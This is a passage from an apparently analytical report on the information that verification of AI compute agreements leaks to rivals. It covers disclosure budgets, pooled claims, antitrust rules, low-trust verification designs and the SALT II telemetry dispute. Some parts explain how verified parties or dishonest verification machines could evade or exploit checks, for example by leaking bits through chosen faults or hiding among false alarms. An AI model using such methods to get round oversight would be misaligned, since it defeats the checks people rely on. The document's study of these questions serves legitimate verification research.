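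Noise protects even less when the same question is answered repeatedly. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out that someone who asks often enough can estimate the true answer from the noisy ones. If each answer is right 95 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three is right more than 99 percent of the time. Noise is more suitable when a developer publishes a measurement instead of a verdict. Uddin and colleagues recommend it when bank supervisors want to track a fairness measure over time, together with a limit on total disclosure over the whole relationship.

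### What a disclosure budget would have to specify

Such a total is a disclosure budget, a limit on how much all the checks under an agreement may reveal together. Bits don't measure harm, so the budget should instead list the secrets and limit how precisely a rival may estimate each one. For example, the parties could agree that no rival should be able to narrow a developer's compute to within a factor of three. If rivals start with the range from 10^24 to 10^28, this allows three adaptive questions about a finished run, and a fourth would break the limit. If compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, the limit also rules out reporting on a fixed threshold more often than about every nine months. If the verifier needs monthly reports to catch violations in time, the parties will learn before signing that those reports would break the limit.

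The budget also needs a list of what counts as disclosure. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a commercial language-model service did its calculations correctly, includes a list that could serve as a template. It covers everything customers may learn besides the model's visible output, including the number of hidden reasoning tokens, the timing of the response, the dates of model updates and the log of outages. It excludes any running count of all requests, because a customer who read the count on two days could subtract to find how busy the service was. A list for an AI agreement would also need to cover refusals and, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* recommends, exchanges that break off early.

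The parties then have to agree on what rivals know at the start and who shares answers with whom. Keeping a separate budget for each verifier does not protect a developer if the verifiers share answers. Mardziel and colleagues suggest assuming that everyone shares everything, but concede that this makes the system less useful, because one verifier's questions use up another's budget. That assumption is still safer when the rivals are states with allies.

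Stored answers cause the same problem over time, because a rival can combine them with records it obtains years later. Mardziel and colleagues cite an estimate that postcode, birth date and gender together could identify 87 percent of Americans in 1990 census data, though a later study put the share at 63 percent for 2000. Daley proposes limiting how long verifiers keep data and giving the inspected party evidence it can audit. These measures would help with an honest verifier, but he accepts that they can't limit what intelligence services infer from other sources. Nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of an answer, so a cautious party would budget as if each one were permanent.

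That makes it hard to renew the budget every year. An old compute figure becomes less useful as the developer builds larger clusters, which is a reason to renew it. But a growth rate stays useful for longer, and each new crossing date improves the estimate. The parties might reasonably renew the budget for questions about individual runs and keep a single lifetime budget for anything that reveals growth.

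Someone also has to test whether the permitted questions stay within the budget, and testing a sample may not be enough. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in language models and examined 30 cases in which at least one of 4,096 prompts made the model leak. Testing 256 randomly chosen prompts would have missed every leak in about 41 percent of these cases. If the list of fixed thresholds is short, the parties can check every possible series of answers.

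Finally, the agreement has to specify what happens when the budget runs out. If verification stops, a developer that plans to cheat will welcome every harmless question, because each one uses up some of the budget. The parties can avoid this by reserving enough of the budget for compliance checks over the whole life of the agreement and using only the remainder for other questions.

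## Joint claims made by several AI developers

Developers can also try to protect their figures by making a joint claim. For example, several of them could prove how many AI chips they own in total without publishing how many each one owns. Outsiders could then follow the industry's growth.

Secure joint computation can add up several developers' figures without anyone seeing another developer's figure. Each developer splits its figure into random-looking pieces and gives one to each of several computers. The computers add up the pieces they receive and combine only the sums. Because the developers publish the total, the method cannot hide anything that someone can work out from it.

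### What members learn by subtraction

Developers A, B and C own 45, 40 and 15 units of chips, and publish a total of 100. B subtracts its own 40 and learns that A and C have 60 between them. If B also knows from other sources that C has between 10 and 20 units, A must have between 40 and 50. If B had previously thought that A was equally likely to have anything from 20 to 80 units, the total would have given it 2.6 bits of information about A's figure.

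An outsider who knows as much about C learns only that A and B together have between 80 and 90 units. A pool therefore hides its members' figures better from outsiders than from other members, who may be the rivals that matter most. In a pool of two, each member learns the other's figure exactly, and in a pool of five, any four members who share their figures can work out the fifth's.

The group can reveal less by proving a loose upper limit on the total. If it proves that the three developers own fewer than 120 units, B can subtract its own 40 and learn that A and C together own fewer than 80. B would already have considered that 75 percent likely, so it gains only 0.4 bits of information.

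The calculation also depends on every member entering its true figure. If B enters 0 instead of 40, the published total is 60. B still learns that the others have 60 units, while A subtracts its own 45 and wrongly concludes that B and C have 15 between them. To prevent this, each member would have to prove in zero knowledge that the figure it entered matches its records.

### "All of us" and "at least one of us"

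A group can also answer a yes or no question, such as whether any member is above a compute limit. If the group proves that the answer is no, everyone who sees the proof learns that every member is within the limit, exactly as if each had published its own proof.

If the answer is yes, the group has proved that "at least one of us is above the limit", but outsiders can't tell which one. A member below the limit learns that a rival is ahead, while a member above it learns nothing because it already knew the claim was true. If C is below the limit and had thought A and B each had an independent 50 percent chance of being above it, C now puts each chance at 67 percent. If A has already proved that it is below the limit, C knows that B is above it.

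When several developers jointly answer whether any of them has a capability, a yes reveals that the capability exists. Unlike Google's signed announcement about its quantum circuits, a joint answer doesn't identify who has the secret, so thieves would have several candidates instead of one.

### Rules from statistical offices

Statistical offices face the subtraction problem whenever they publish totals for businesses. If a region has two steelworks, each owner can subtract its own output from the region's total to find the other's. The offices' rules for when to withhold a total assume well-informed readers. For example, documentation for τ-ARGUS, a program from Statistics Netherlands, assumes that an intruder can identify the largest contributors to a figure.

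The simplest rule sets a minimum number of contributors, often three. A contributor then can't find a rival's exact figure by subtracting its own from the total, but it may still get a very close estimate. A dominance rule withholds the total if the n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it. With n = 2 and k = 80, an office would withhold the total of 100, because A and B account for 85 percent of it.

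The p-percent rule looks directly at how well one contributor can estimate another's figure. The contributor with the second-largest figure, x₂, is in the best position to estimate the largest, x₁. It subtracts its own figure from the total X and treats everything left as x₁. Its error is then the sum of all the smaller contributions, and the office withholds the total if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

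In the example, B would estimate A's figure at 60, which is 15 units, or 33 percent, too high. An office with p set at 20 would publish the total.

But this calculation assumes that B knows nothing about C. A stricter version, the pq rule, accounts for what contributors already know about the smaller ones. If B knows C's figure to within 5 units, it can estimate A's to within 5 units, or 11 percent. The office would then withhold the total. The stricter version seems right for AI developers, since they follow each other's chip purchases and building projects closely.

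*Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* (Merola, 2018), a paper from Italy's statistical office, shows that the dominance and p-percent rules both set a minimum relative error for any estimate of a contributor's figure. Developers setting up a pool could therefore agree on that minimum directly instead of choosing a rule, for instance that no member should be able to estimate another's number of chips to within 20 percent.

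Withholding a total may not protect it if readers can work it out from other tables. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* (Linehan and Dineen), guidance from Ireland's statistics office, treats this as secondary disclosure. If a government published the number of AI chips in the country, and separately the number owned by everyone except A, B and C, anyone could subtract the second number from the first to get the total that the three had withheld.

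### What competition law allows

Competition authorities also have to decide when a pooled figure is safe, though their aim is to protect customers rather than the companies' secrets. Companies that can see each other's prices and output find it easier to stop competing.

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to have "safe harbours", conditions under which they would not normally challenge an exchange of information. The 1996 safe harbour for health care required a third party to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to come from at least five firms, none contributing more than 25 percent of it. Companies in other industries relied on these conditions too.

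No US safe harbours of this kind remain. In 2023, the DOJ and FTC withdrew the policy statements that contained them, and in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They now judge each case on its facts, according to a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The agencies began work on a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). In their request for comments, DOJ and FTC (2026) conceded that the 2024 withdrawal had left industry without guidance. They were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover.

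The best current guide to the DOJ's thinking is its case against Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collected detailed data from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent them reports. The reports usually listed the companies and plants taking part, but didn't show which figures belonged to which. The government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that processors routinely worked this out. A Butterball employee boasted of identifying companies in one report "with 100% certainty". A Tyson manager testified that once he had identified a plant in one report, he could find it in the others, because Agri Stats often gave numbers to four decimal places. The government's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent after pork processors stopped taking part.

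The parties settled before trial, so no court ruled on these allegations. In May 2026 they proposed a judgment, which needs a court's approval. It would bar Agri Stats from giving processors its sales reports or most data about individual plants. Agri Stats could still publish averages for costs and production if the data are on average at least 45 days old. If a report covers at least half of US sales, each average would have to come from three or more processors, none contributing over 70 percent. An Agri Stats subsidiary that publishes more general price reports would face a stricter test for new product categories. Mondaq's *Crying Fowl* calls the settlement the DOJ's most detailed statement yet on the limits of permissible benchmarking.

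These tests give different answers for the same three developers:

| Rule | Condition for publishing a figure | Total of 45, 40 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contributors | At least three | Publish |
| Dominance (n = 2, k = 80) | Two largest have at most 80 percent | Withhold |
| p-percent (p = 20) | B's estimate of A is off by at least 20 percent | Publish |
| pq version, if B knows C to within 5 units | The same | Withhold |
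| US health-care safe harbour, now withdrawn | Five firms, none above 25 percent | Withhold |
| Agri Stats averages | Three firms, none above 70 percent | Publish |
| New categories in the subsidiary's price reports | Five firms, none above 50 percent | Withhold |

The condition for Agri Stats' averages would give AI developers little protection on its own. Three developers with 69, 30 and 1 units would meet it, yet the one with 30 could subtract its own figure from the total of 100 and estimate the largest at 70, an error of 1.4 percent. The rule on age would not help much either, because a rival that knows the growth rate can correct for the delay. If compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, as in the earlier example, it grows 21 percent in 45 days.

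The EU has no safe harbour for information exchange. JD Supra's *The New EU Horizontal Cooperation* explains that the European Commission's guidelines require a separate assessment of each exchange, but treat aggregated and historical data as unlikely to be sensitive. The age at which data counts as historical depends on the market, according to HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023). Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* says that members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the final aggregate.

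Secure joint computation meets that last condition almost by design. But HSF Kramer adds that the more lenient view of aggregates applies if nobody can attribute them to a particular company, and a member of a pool of two or three may be able to do so by subtracting its own figure. Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* also mentions that companies outside the exchange may suffer if the information is strategically important and covers much of the market. A total for the leading AI developers would probably meet both conditions. Publishing it would remove most of the outsiders' disadvantage, but would also give the total to rival states.

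### Why verification looks like collusion

The DOJ's explanation of the Agri Stats settlement raises a more basic problem for AI agreements. It says that shared information is riskier when competitors trust its accuracy, and that colluding companies can use such information to catch and punish members who break their agreement. Verification is supposed to provide accurate information that exposes violators, so a cryptographic proof would make a pooled figure more useful for safety and, for the same reason, more suspicious to a competition authority.

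In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down AI development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company doing so on its own for safety. Although the suit isn't about an exchange of data, a joint compute report would be an obvious way to monitor such an agreement.

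The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's reaction under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another US official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

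Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Two suggested a business review letter, in which the DOJ tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would suit a pooled claim, since the developers could specify in advance what they would compute and who would see it.

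### Pooling at the frontier

Pooling protects members best when there are many of them and none is very large. Frontier AI has few developers, and some are much larger than others. A 2026 blueprint for US federal regulation from ARI, an advocacy group, is meant for only "a handful" of developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million in the past year. Leaving members' names out of a report, as the Agri Stats settlement requires, would achieve little because the leading developers are well known.

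Changes in membership allow another kind of subtraction. If C leaves and the next total is 85, everyone can see that C had 15 units, including outsiders who could not have worked it out before. Growth blurs this, though not by much. At 4.6 times a year, A and B would grow from 85 units to about 125 in a quarter. An observer who knew only that quarterly growth was between 40 and 55 percent could still conclude that C had between 11 and 20 units when it left. (Even with a fixed membership, a series of totals reveals the group's growth rate.)

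Pooling is least suited to enforcement. If each of the three developers may own at most 50 units, a total of 100 doesn't show that they all comply, since one might have 90 and the others 5 each. Only a total above 150 would prove a violation, and it wouldn't show who was responsible. Asking the group whether any developer is above the limit would detect every violation. But if the answer is yes, the verifier still has to find the violator, so the developers would have to prove their compliance one by one or let a trusted body see their individual results. A total is better suited to a limit on the whole group, but then each developer is tempted to take more than its share and let the others cut back.

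Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 include some of what a pooled claim would need. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a system that computes on data from many owners and automatically withholds the total unless enough of them took part. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers letting several parties jointly control training runs with cryptographic keys. Nobody has built a prototype of this, and it is unclear what should happen when one of the parties doesn't respond. The scheme would also control whether a run may start rather than prove a fact about the group.

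*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports a working trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, ran only code both had approved, so Anthropic didn't see the questions and the institute didn't see the model. The evaluation took under two hours. The trial involved one developer and one evaluator, but several developers could use the same kind of enclave to add up their figures.

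In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes developers "pooling" knowledge about specific risks, such as a new threat or an early finding from safety tests. Developers can share such warnings without adding up their chips, so no one can use subtraction to work out how many each developer has.

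## What the existence, timing and choice of checks reveal

A developer can encrypt its reports so that outsiders cannot read the verdicts, but a rival with a source in the regulator's office may still learn that a report arrived on 3 March, or that inspectors spent the following week at a particular data centre. A zero-knowledge proof does not hide any of this, because its guarantee covers what happens during a check, not the decision to hold one.

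### Event-triggered and scheduled reports

Many rules require a report when something happens. Under the EU AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches the 10^25 threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Anyone who learns the date of the notice can tell roughly when that happened, even without seeing its contents.

Suppose a rival is sure that a developer will cross some threshold within a year, but considers every day equally likely. A same-day report gives the rival log2(365), or 8.5 bits of information about the date. A report that may come up to two weeks late gives about 4.7 bits. If the developer reports at the end of every quarter, whether or not anything has happened, the arrival of a report reveals nothing. A rival that also reads the verdict learns only the quarter in which the developer crossed the threshold, which is 2 bits.

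Quarterly reports delay detection by about 45 days on average. A developer could start and finish a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B (about 67 days) between two reports.

A fixed schedule also makes each check less alarming. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft with standard sensors over each other's territory. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, credit it with creating predictable patterns of interaction between rival militaries. But fixed dates suit reports better than inspections, because a cheat who knows when inspectors are coming can remove the evidence first.

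### A notice that training has begun

Suppose a rival learns on day 0 that a developer has started a large training run. Training takes 90 days and safety testing another 60, so the developer releases the model on day 150. The rival could respond in several ways, and each takes time. With some assumed preparation times, the notice stays useful for this long:

| What the rival could do | Time needed | Last day the notice helps |
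|---|---|---|
| Train a competing model by the release date | 120 days | 30 |
| Disrupt the run before training ends | 30 days | 60 |
| Patch its own software before the release, in case the model is good at hacking | 45 days | 105 |
| Steal the finished weights | 60 days | No fixed limit |

The notice becomes less useful for disruption as each deadline passes. (Some strategists want rivals to be able to threaten disruption, as a deterrent.) But even an old notice can help spies choose a target for theft, because finished weights are worth more than half-trained ones and stay valuable after the release, unless the developer publishes them.

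A rival that already watches the developer's power use and chip deliveries learns little from the notice. A rival that knows less may overreact, because the notice shows only that the run is above some threshold. It might imagine a much larger run, rush its own model and cut its safety tests short.

Checks during a training run can also reveal roughly how many chips the developer is using. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes hashes at every training step, so an observer could see when the machines stop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. If another developer's hashes stopped 16 times a day, a rival could use that rate to estimate that the developer had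 about 33,000 chips running. The estimate would be rough, since newer or better-run hardware may fail at a different rate.

Developers can hide such pauses by releasing results at fixed times. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does this on a small scale. In some runs, its system extended each proof to a fixed duration and shuffled the processing order so that the timing would not depend on the training data.

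### Delayed release

A developer can also give notice of a run while keeping the notice secret until later. On day 0 it publishes a hash of the notice mixed with a secret random number, and on day 90 it reveals the notice and the number. Everyone can then confirm that the developer gave notice on time. To keep the hash from revealing that a run exists, the developer has to publish one every week, hashing a dummy message when it has no run to report.

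In the example above, a rival that reads the notice on day 90 is too late to compete or disrupt the run, but it still has 15 days in which to start patching its software. The cost is that nobody can stop a forbidden run during those 90 days. This weakens deterrence as well. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assumes that a state won't cheat if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

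A state has less to fear from being caught if it expects to have the finished model before anyone can react, so a footnote warns that the consequences have to come in time.

### What the choice of site gives away

When secret intelligence leads inspectors to a site, their choice can expose the intelligence. Suppose a state has 20 data centres and is hiding a forbidden training run in one of them. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the verifier has a source who knows which one, and that a verifier without a source would choose at random. The verifier then asks to inspect exactly that site. The state's estimate that there is a source rises to

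0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/20) = 69 percent,

and it has good reason to start looking for the informant.

This risk arose in North Korea in 1992 and 1993, when the IAEA suspected that the country had undeclared plutonium. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from a US national laboratory, an official who worked on the case recalls that the IAEA pressed for access to more facilities. It knew about some from intelligence and others from satellite images that intelligence agencies controlled. The images showed a waste site that the North Koreans had covered with earth, grass and trees. On 9 February 1993, according to the IAEA, its director general requested access to two locations that he had reason to believe held nuclear waste. North Korea refused. Officials then showed the satellite images to the IAEA's governing board, which backed the request.

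The agency named the two sites, which let North Korea infer that its camouflage had failed. The images also revealed something about what foreign satellites could see. The case also exposed how much a laboratory could learn from samples wiped from surfaces. North Korea had let inspectors take these samples without realising this, and PNNL's interviewee recalls that it found out "with great anguish". Despite these disclosures, inspectors still had no access to the sites when the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993.

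Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods. They think international organisations equipped to keep the intelligence secret can help. Acton (2014) also accepts in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides, but considers it critical because agencies can find the first signs of secret activity and inspectors have the legitimacy to go and look.

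States also withhold intelligence for reasons other than protecting sources. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the CIA shared nothing with UN inspectors about 21 of the 105 suspect sites it had listed as high or medium priority. In *Flawed Intelligence Assessments* (Levin, 2004), a US senator quotes the CIA's explanation that it had passed on what it judged would be fruitful. He suspected that full disclosure would have made it harder to go to war. Neither explanation mentions protecting sources.

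The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that no member has ever used this right. In the treaty's first five years, the US repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. One reason may have been fear of exposing a source, though a government might equally fear finding nothing.

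*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, copies this mechanism and combines it with national intelligence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also expects intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres. An AI agreement built this way would face the same problem the IAEA did.

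The choice of what to examine can reveal as much as the choice of site. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how customers could audit a company that fine-tunes models for them. A customer worried about poisoned training data would check the part of the record where data enters at each step. A customer worried that the company had swapped the model would check any one block of layers at each step. A company that sees the requests can guess which kind of cheating the customer suspects.

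### Dummy checks and random samples

Inspectors can hide a real target among dummies. If the verifier in the earlier example inspects the suspicious site and nine others chosen at random, the guilty state can no longer infer much from the visit. A verifier without a source would have had a 50 percent chance of including that site, so the state's estimate of the probability that there is a source rises only from 10 to 18 percent. This takes ten times as many inspections, and the inspectors have to visit the sites in random order and spend the same amount of time at each.

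Random sampling removes the inspector's choice altogether. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe one way to do it:

1. The data holder publishes a commitment to every item in its dataset and registers it with independent servers.
2. Everyone waits for a public randomness beacon, a network that produces a new random number every few seconds and that neither side controls.
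3. The number from two rounds later selects the items to check.

The data holder can't know in advance which items to clean up, and the auditor can't steer the sample towards items it wants to see. The holder must also use a name for the draw that both sides agreed on beforehand, so it can't secretly discard an unlucky draw and try again. *OVIG* (2026) uses the same order of events for AI training, with a seed that combines the developer's commitments and later public randomness. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), a hash of the record determines whether a training step is checked. The developer must not be able to predict the result of any such rule, or it could adjust a record until it escaped the check.

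The odds are the same as in the audit of training steps described earlier. If 1 percent of the records are bad, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99^300), which takes a month at ten checks a day. If only 0.1 percent are bad, reaching the same probability takes 3,000 checks, or about ten months. A verifier that already knew where to look would need only one check. If it checks at random to keep its source secret, it needs hundreds or thousands of extra checks and weeks or months more time.

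The proofs can require only a modest amount of computing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses a figure of 803 seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, one chip would take just under three days to produce 300 proofs. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of records, so a very large data centre needs no more of them than a small one. The paper estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large.

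Random sampling works only on records that the developer has committed to. It can't find an undeclared data centre, so the verifier still needs intelligence for that, and acting on the intelligence reveals something about what the verifier knows. For declared sites, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

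### Low-trust designs from 2026

Several designs from 2026 apply these remedies to states that trust neither each other nor each other's hardware. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a June working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devices on the network cables hash all traffic in and out of a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick some hashes at random, and the prover must then feed the matching data into a sealed room in its own facility. There, at least three sets of computers repeat the calculations. The prover trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last, and no result leaves the room unless all the sets agree.

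Because the devices record everything, the date of a check reveals little about the date of whatever prompted it. A verifier that hears a rumour in May can wait for the regular sample in July and include records from February. The hashes also don't show what kind of activity they cover.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an ICML 2026 conference paper, proposes recording commitments to encrypted traffic and periodically asking the prover to explain a randomly selected output. It also proposes defences against leaks through timing. A device that the prover controls re-times the outgoing hashes so that the verifier's equipment can't encode secrets in the gaps between them. The number of hashes could still show how busy the servers are, unless traffic flows at a constant rate. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose fixing the number of packets per connection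 in each short time window, which leaves little to observe beyond the times when connections open and close.

Some of the remaining disclosures are optional. The working paper lets the prover publish labels for its hashes, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", so that the verifier can ask better-targeted questions. With labels, the verifier learns how the servers divide their time, and the prover learns which activities interest the verifier. The verifier can also send new screening software into the sealed room to search old records for a new kind of violation. If both sides have to sign the software before it runs, the prover can read it and see what the verifier is looking for.

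### What an escalation would disclose

When a check goes wrong, a targeted investigation replaces random selection. The working paper distinguishes three cases. If the prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the calculation doesn't reproduce the recorded output, the prover may have lied or something may have broken. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result comes out, but everyone knows that they disagreed.

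By default, a clean check releases only the hashes that the verifier asked about. After a suspected violation, the result could also identify the suspicious hashes. Both sides know when they received each hash, so the verifier would learn when the suspicious activity happened and on which group of servers. The parties are then supposed to follow an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more, until they can tell a technical fault from cheating. The paper does not specify these steps and asks readers what experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could contribute.

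The verifier could also cause faults on purpose. If its computers disagree with the others only when the secret data have some property, the disagreement reveals one bit. The paper proposes an agreed limit on faults, but counting one bit for each fault would set that limit too high. A dishonest machine that may spoil 10 of 1,000 checks can choose which 10 in about 2.6 × 10^23 ways. If it can store secrets between checks, it could leak up to 78 bits this way. Wiping its memory after every check would reduce the leak.

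False alarms may matter more in practice. Commenters on the online version of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* objected that AI systems screening for forbidden uses will produce many false alarms, and that a cheat could hide among them until the verifier stopped taking alarms seriously. Each false alarm would also make an honest developer disclose more than the original check required. If one clean record in 1,000 sets off an alarm, a developer that goes through 3,000 random checks has a 95 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The parties could disguise real investigations by also ordering some at random after clean checks, but that would expose even more of an honest developer's data.

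## The disputes over encrypted missile telemetry

A verifier that asks for particular evidence reveals which evidence it knows how to use. The US faced this problem in the 1970s while negotiating SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons. American listening posts picked up telemetry, the measurements that a test missile radios to its engineers during flight, and analysts used it to estimate what each Soviet missile could do. When the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of this telemetry, the US could hardly object without indicating which measurements it needed.

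### What telemetry shows

SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a modified missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from the old one's by more than 5 percent. Launch-weight is the whole missile's weight, and throw-weight is the weight it can send towards its targets, including the warheads and the equipment that releases them. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union wouldn't disclose its missiles' specifications, so the US had to calculate them from what it could observe and intercept.

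A simple case shows how telemetry gives a missile's weight. Suppose an engine runs at constant thrust above the atmosphere. The missile has mass m when its accelerometer reads a₁, and the reading rises to a₂ after the engine has burned a mass f of fuel. Thrust equals mass times acceleration, so

m × a₁ = (m − f) × a₂, which gives m = f × a₂ / (a₂ − a₁).

If the accelerations are 20 and 40 metres per second squared, and the engine burned 5 tons of fuel between the two readings, the missile weighed 10 tons at the first reading. An analyst who has the accelerations but not the fuel flow learns only that the missile lost half its mass, which could be true of a missile of any size. An American official told Aviation Week that range, throw-weight and launch-weight would be hard to determine without the fuel-flow data (Robinson, 1979, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*).

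The broadcasts also carried measurements that had nothing to do with the treaty. Guidance data, for example, could help show a missile's accuracy, which SALT II didn't limit. Data from the reentry vehicle, which carries a warhead back into the atmosphere, could show whether the design worked. Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, quotes a source who knew that the Soviets were having trouble with one warhead for the SS-18, their largest modern missile. A military has good reasons to hide such information whether or not it is cheating.

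In July 1972 a CIA official heard that the US Air Force planned to encrypt the telemetry from all American missile tests by 1974. Brandwein (1972), in *Note to Mr. Duckett from David S. Brandwein*, worried that this might violate the proposed treaty on missile defences. The treaty barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification by "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts.

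### A word that negotiators could not use

For several years Washington forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry, the Washington Post recounted in 1986. They tried to restrict "deliberate concealment measures" without naming telemetry, the main example, until a Soviet negotiator used the word himself. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign signals for the US, opposed any discussion of specifics because that would reveal what the US could intercept, according to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, by the agency's historian Thomas Johnson (1998).

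These two accounts differ on who opened the subject. In Johnson's, the problem became so urgent that the American negotiators had to raise it. Both could be right if a Soviet negotiator said the word first and the Americans later raised the details. Neither account gives a date or names the Soviet negotiator, and the Post's version is a journalist's retelling seven years after the treaty. It is better established that the US kept quiet to protect its intelligence, since an internal history and a newspaper both report it.

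The White House was discussing a ban on telemetry denial by July 1977. Declassified minutes, published as the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, show that senior officials decided to push for a ban on every form of it, including "encapsulation", in which the missile records its data on board and drops the recording in a capsule. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to put the proposal to the Soviets yet. The minutes don't record his reason.

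A total ban on encrypting telemetry would have protected American secrets better than a partial one, because the United States could have protested any encrypted channel, whether it needed that channel or not. When only some encryption is illegal, each protest reveals something about what the verifier needs.

Suppose a missile transmits on 50 channels and the other side needs just one of them. The tester could encrypt half the channels, see whether that brings a protest, and then divide the suspect half again. Six tests would identify the channel, because 2^6 is more than 50. A rival could use the same halving method to find a developer's training compute, but in the missile case the inspected party runs the tests. Nothing in the declassified record shows that the Soviet Union did this on purpose, though it always knew what it had encrypted when a protest arrived.

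### The compromise of December 1978

The Soviet Union had been encrypting some telemetry since the mid-1970s. On 29 July 1978 it tested an SS-18 and encrypted data from the reentry vehicle. Officials told Kaiser that until then it had left the data relevant to verification unencrypted.

In October the US sought a written understanding on which test data the two sides could scramble, but Moscow refused. Agreeing on such a list would have required the US to reveal at least some of what it needed. Citing unnamed sources, Beecher (1978) reported in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* that Turner then pressed for a total ban on scrambling and told the White House that without one he would have to warn the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify.

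Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed the question in Geneva just before Christmas, and two of Vance's cables record what happened. On 22 December Vance (1978), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State*, wrote that he understood Gromyko to have accepted the day before the principle that the parties would ban telemetry denial that impeded verification. But Gromyko hadn't acknowledged that telemetry denial could ever impede verification, and the Soviet position had been that telemetry was irrelevant to verification.

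The next day Gromyko accepted modified wording and said he would recommend it to the Politburo. Vance had told him that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording, and Gromyko "did not contradict" him, according to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978).

Pointing to a test reveals less than naming the channel the US needed. If the Soviets had encrypted 25 of 50 channels on 29 July, and the US needed only one of the 50, the complaint would have given them one bit of information by narrowing the possibilities to those 25. Naming the channel would have given them 5.6 bits. The drawback is that the two sides had agreed that the test was an example without agreeing on why, and Gromyko had agreed only by staying silent.

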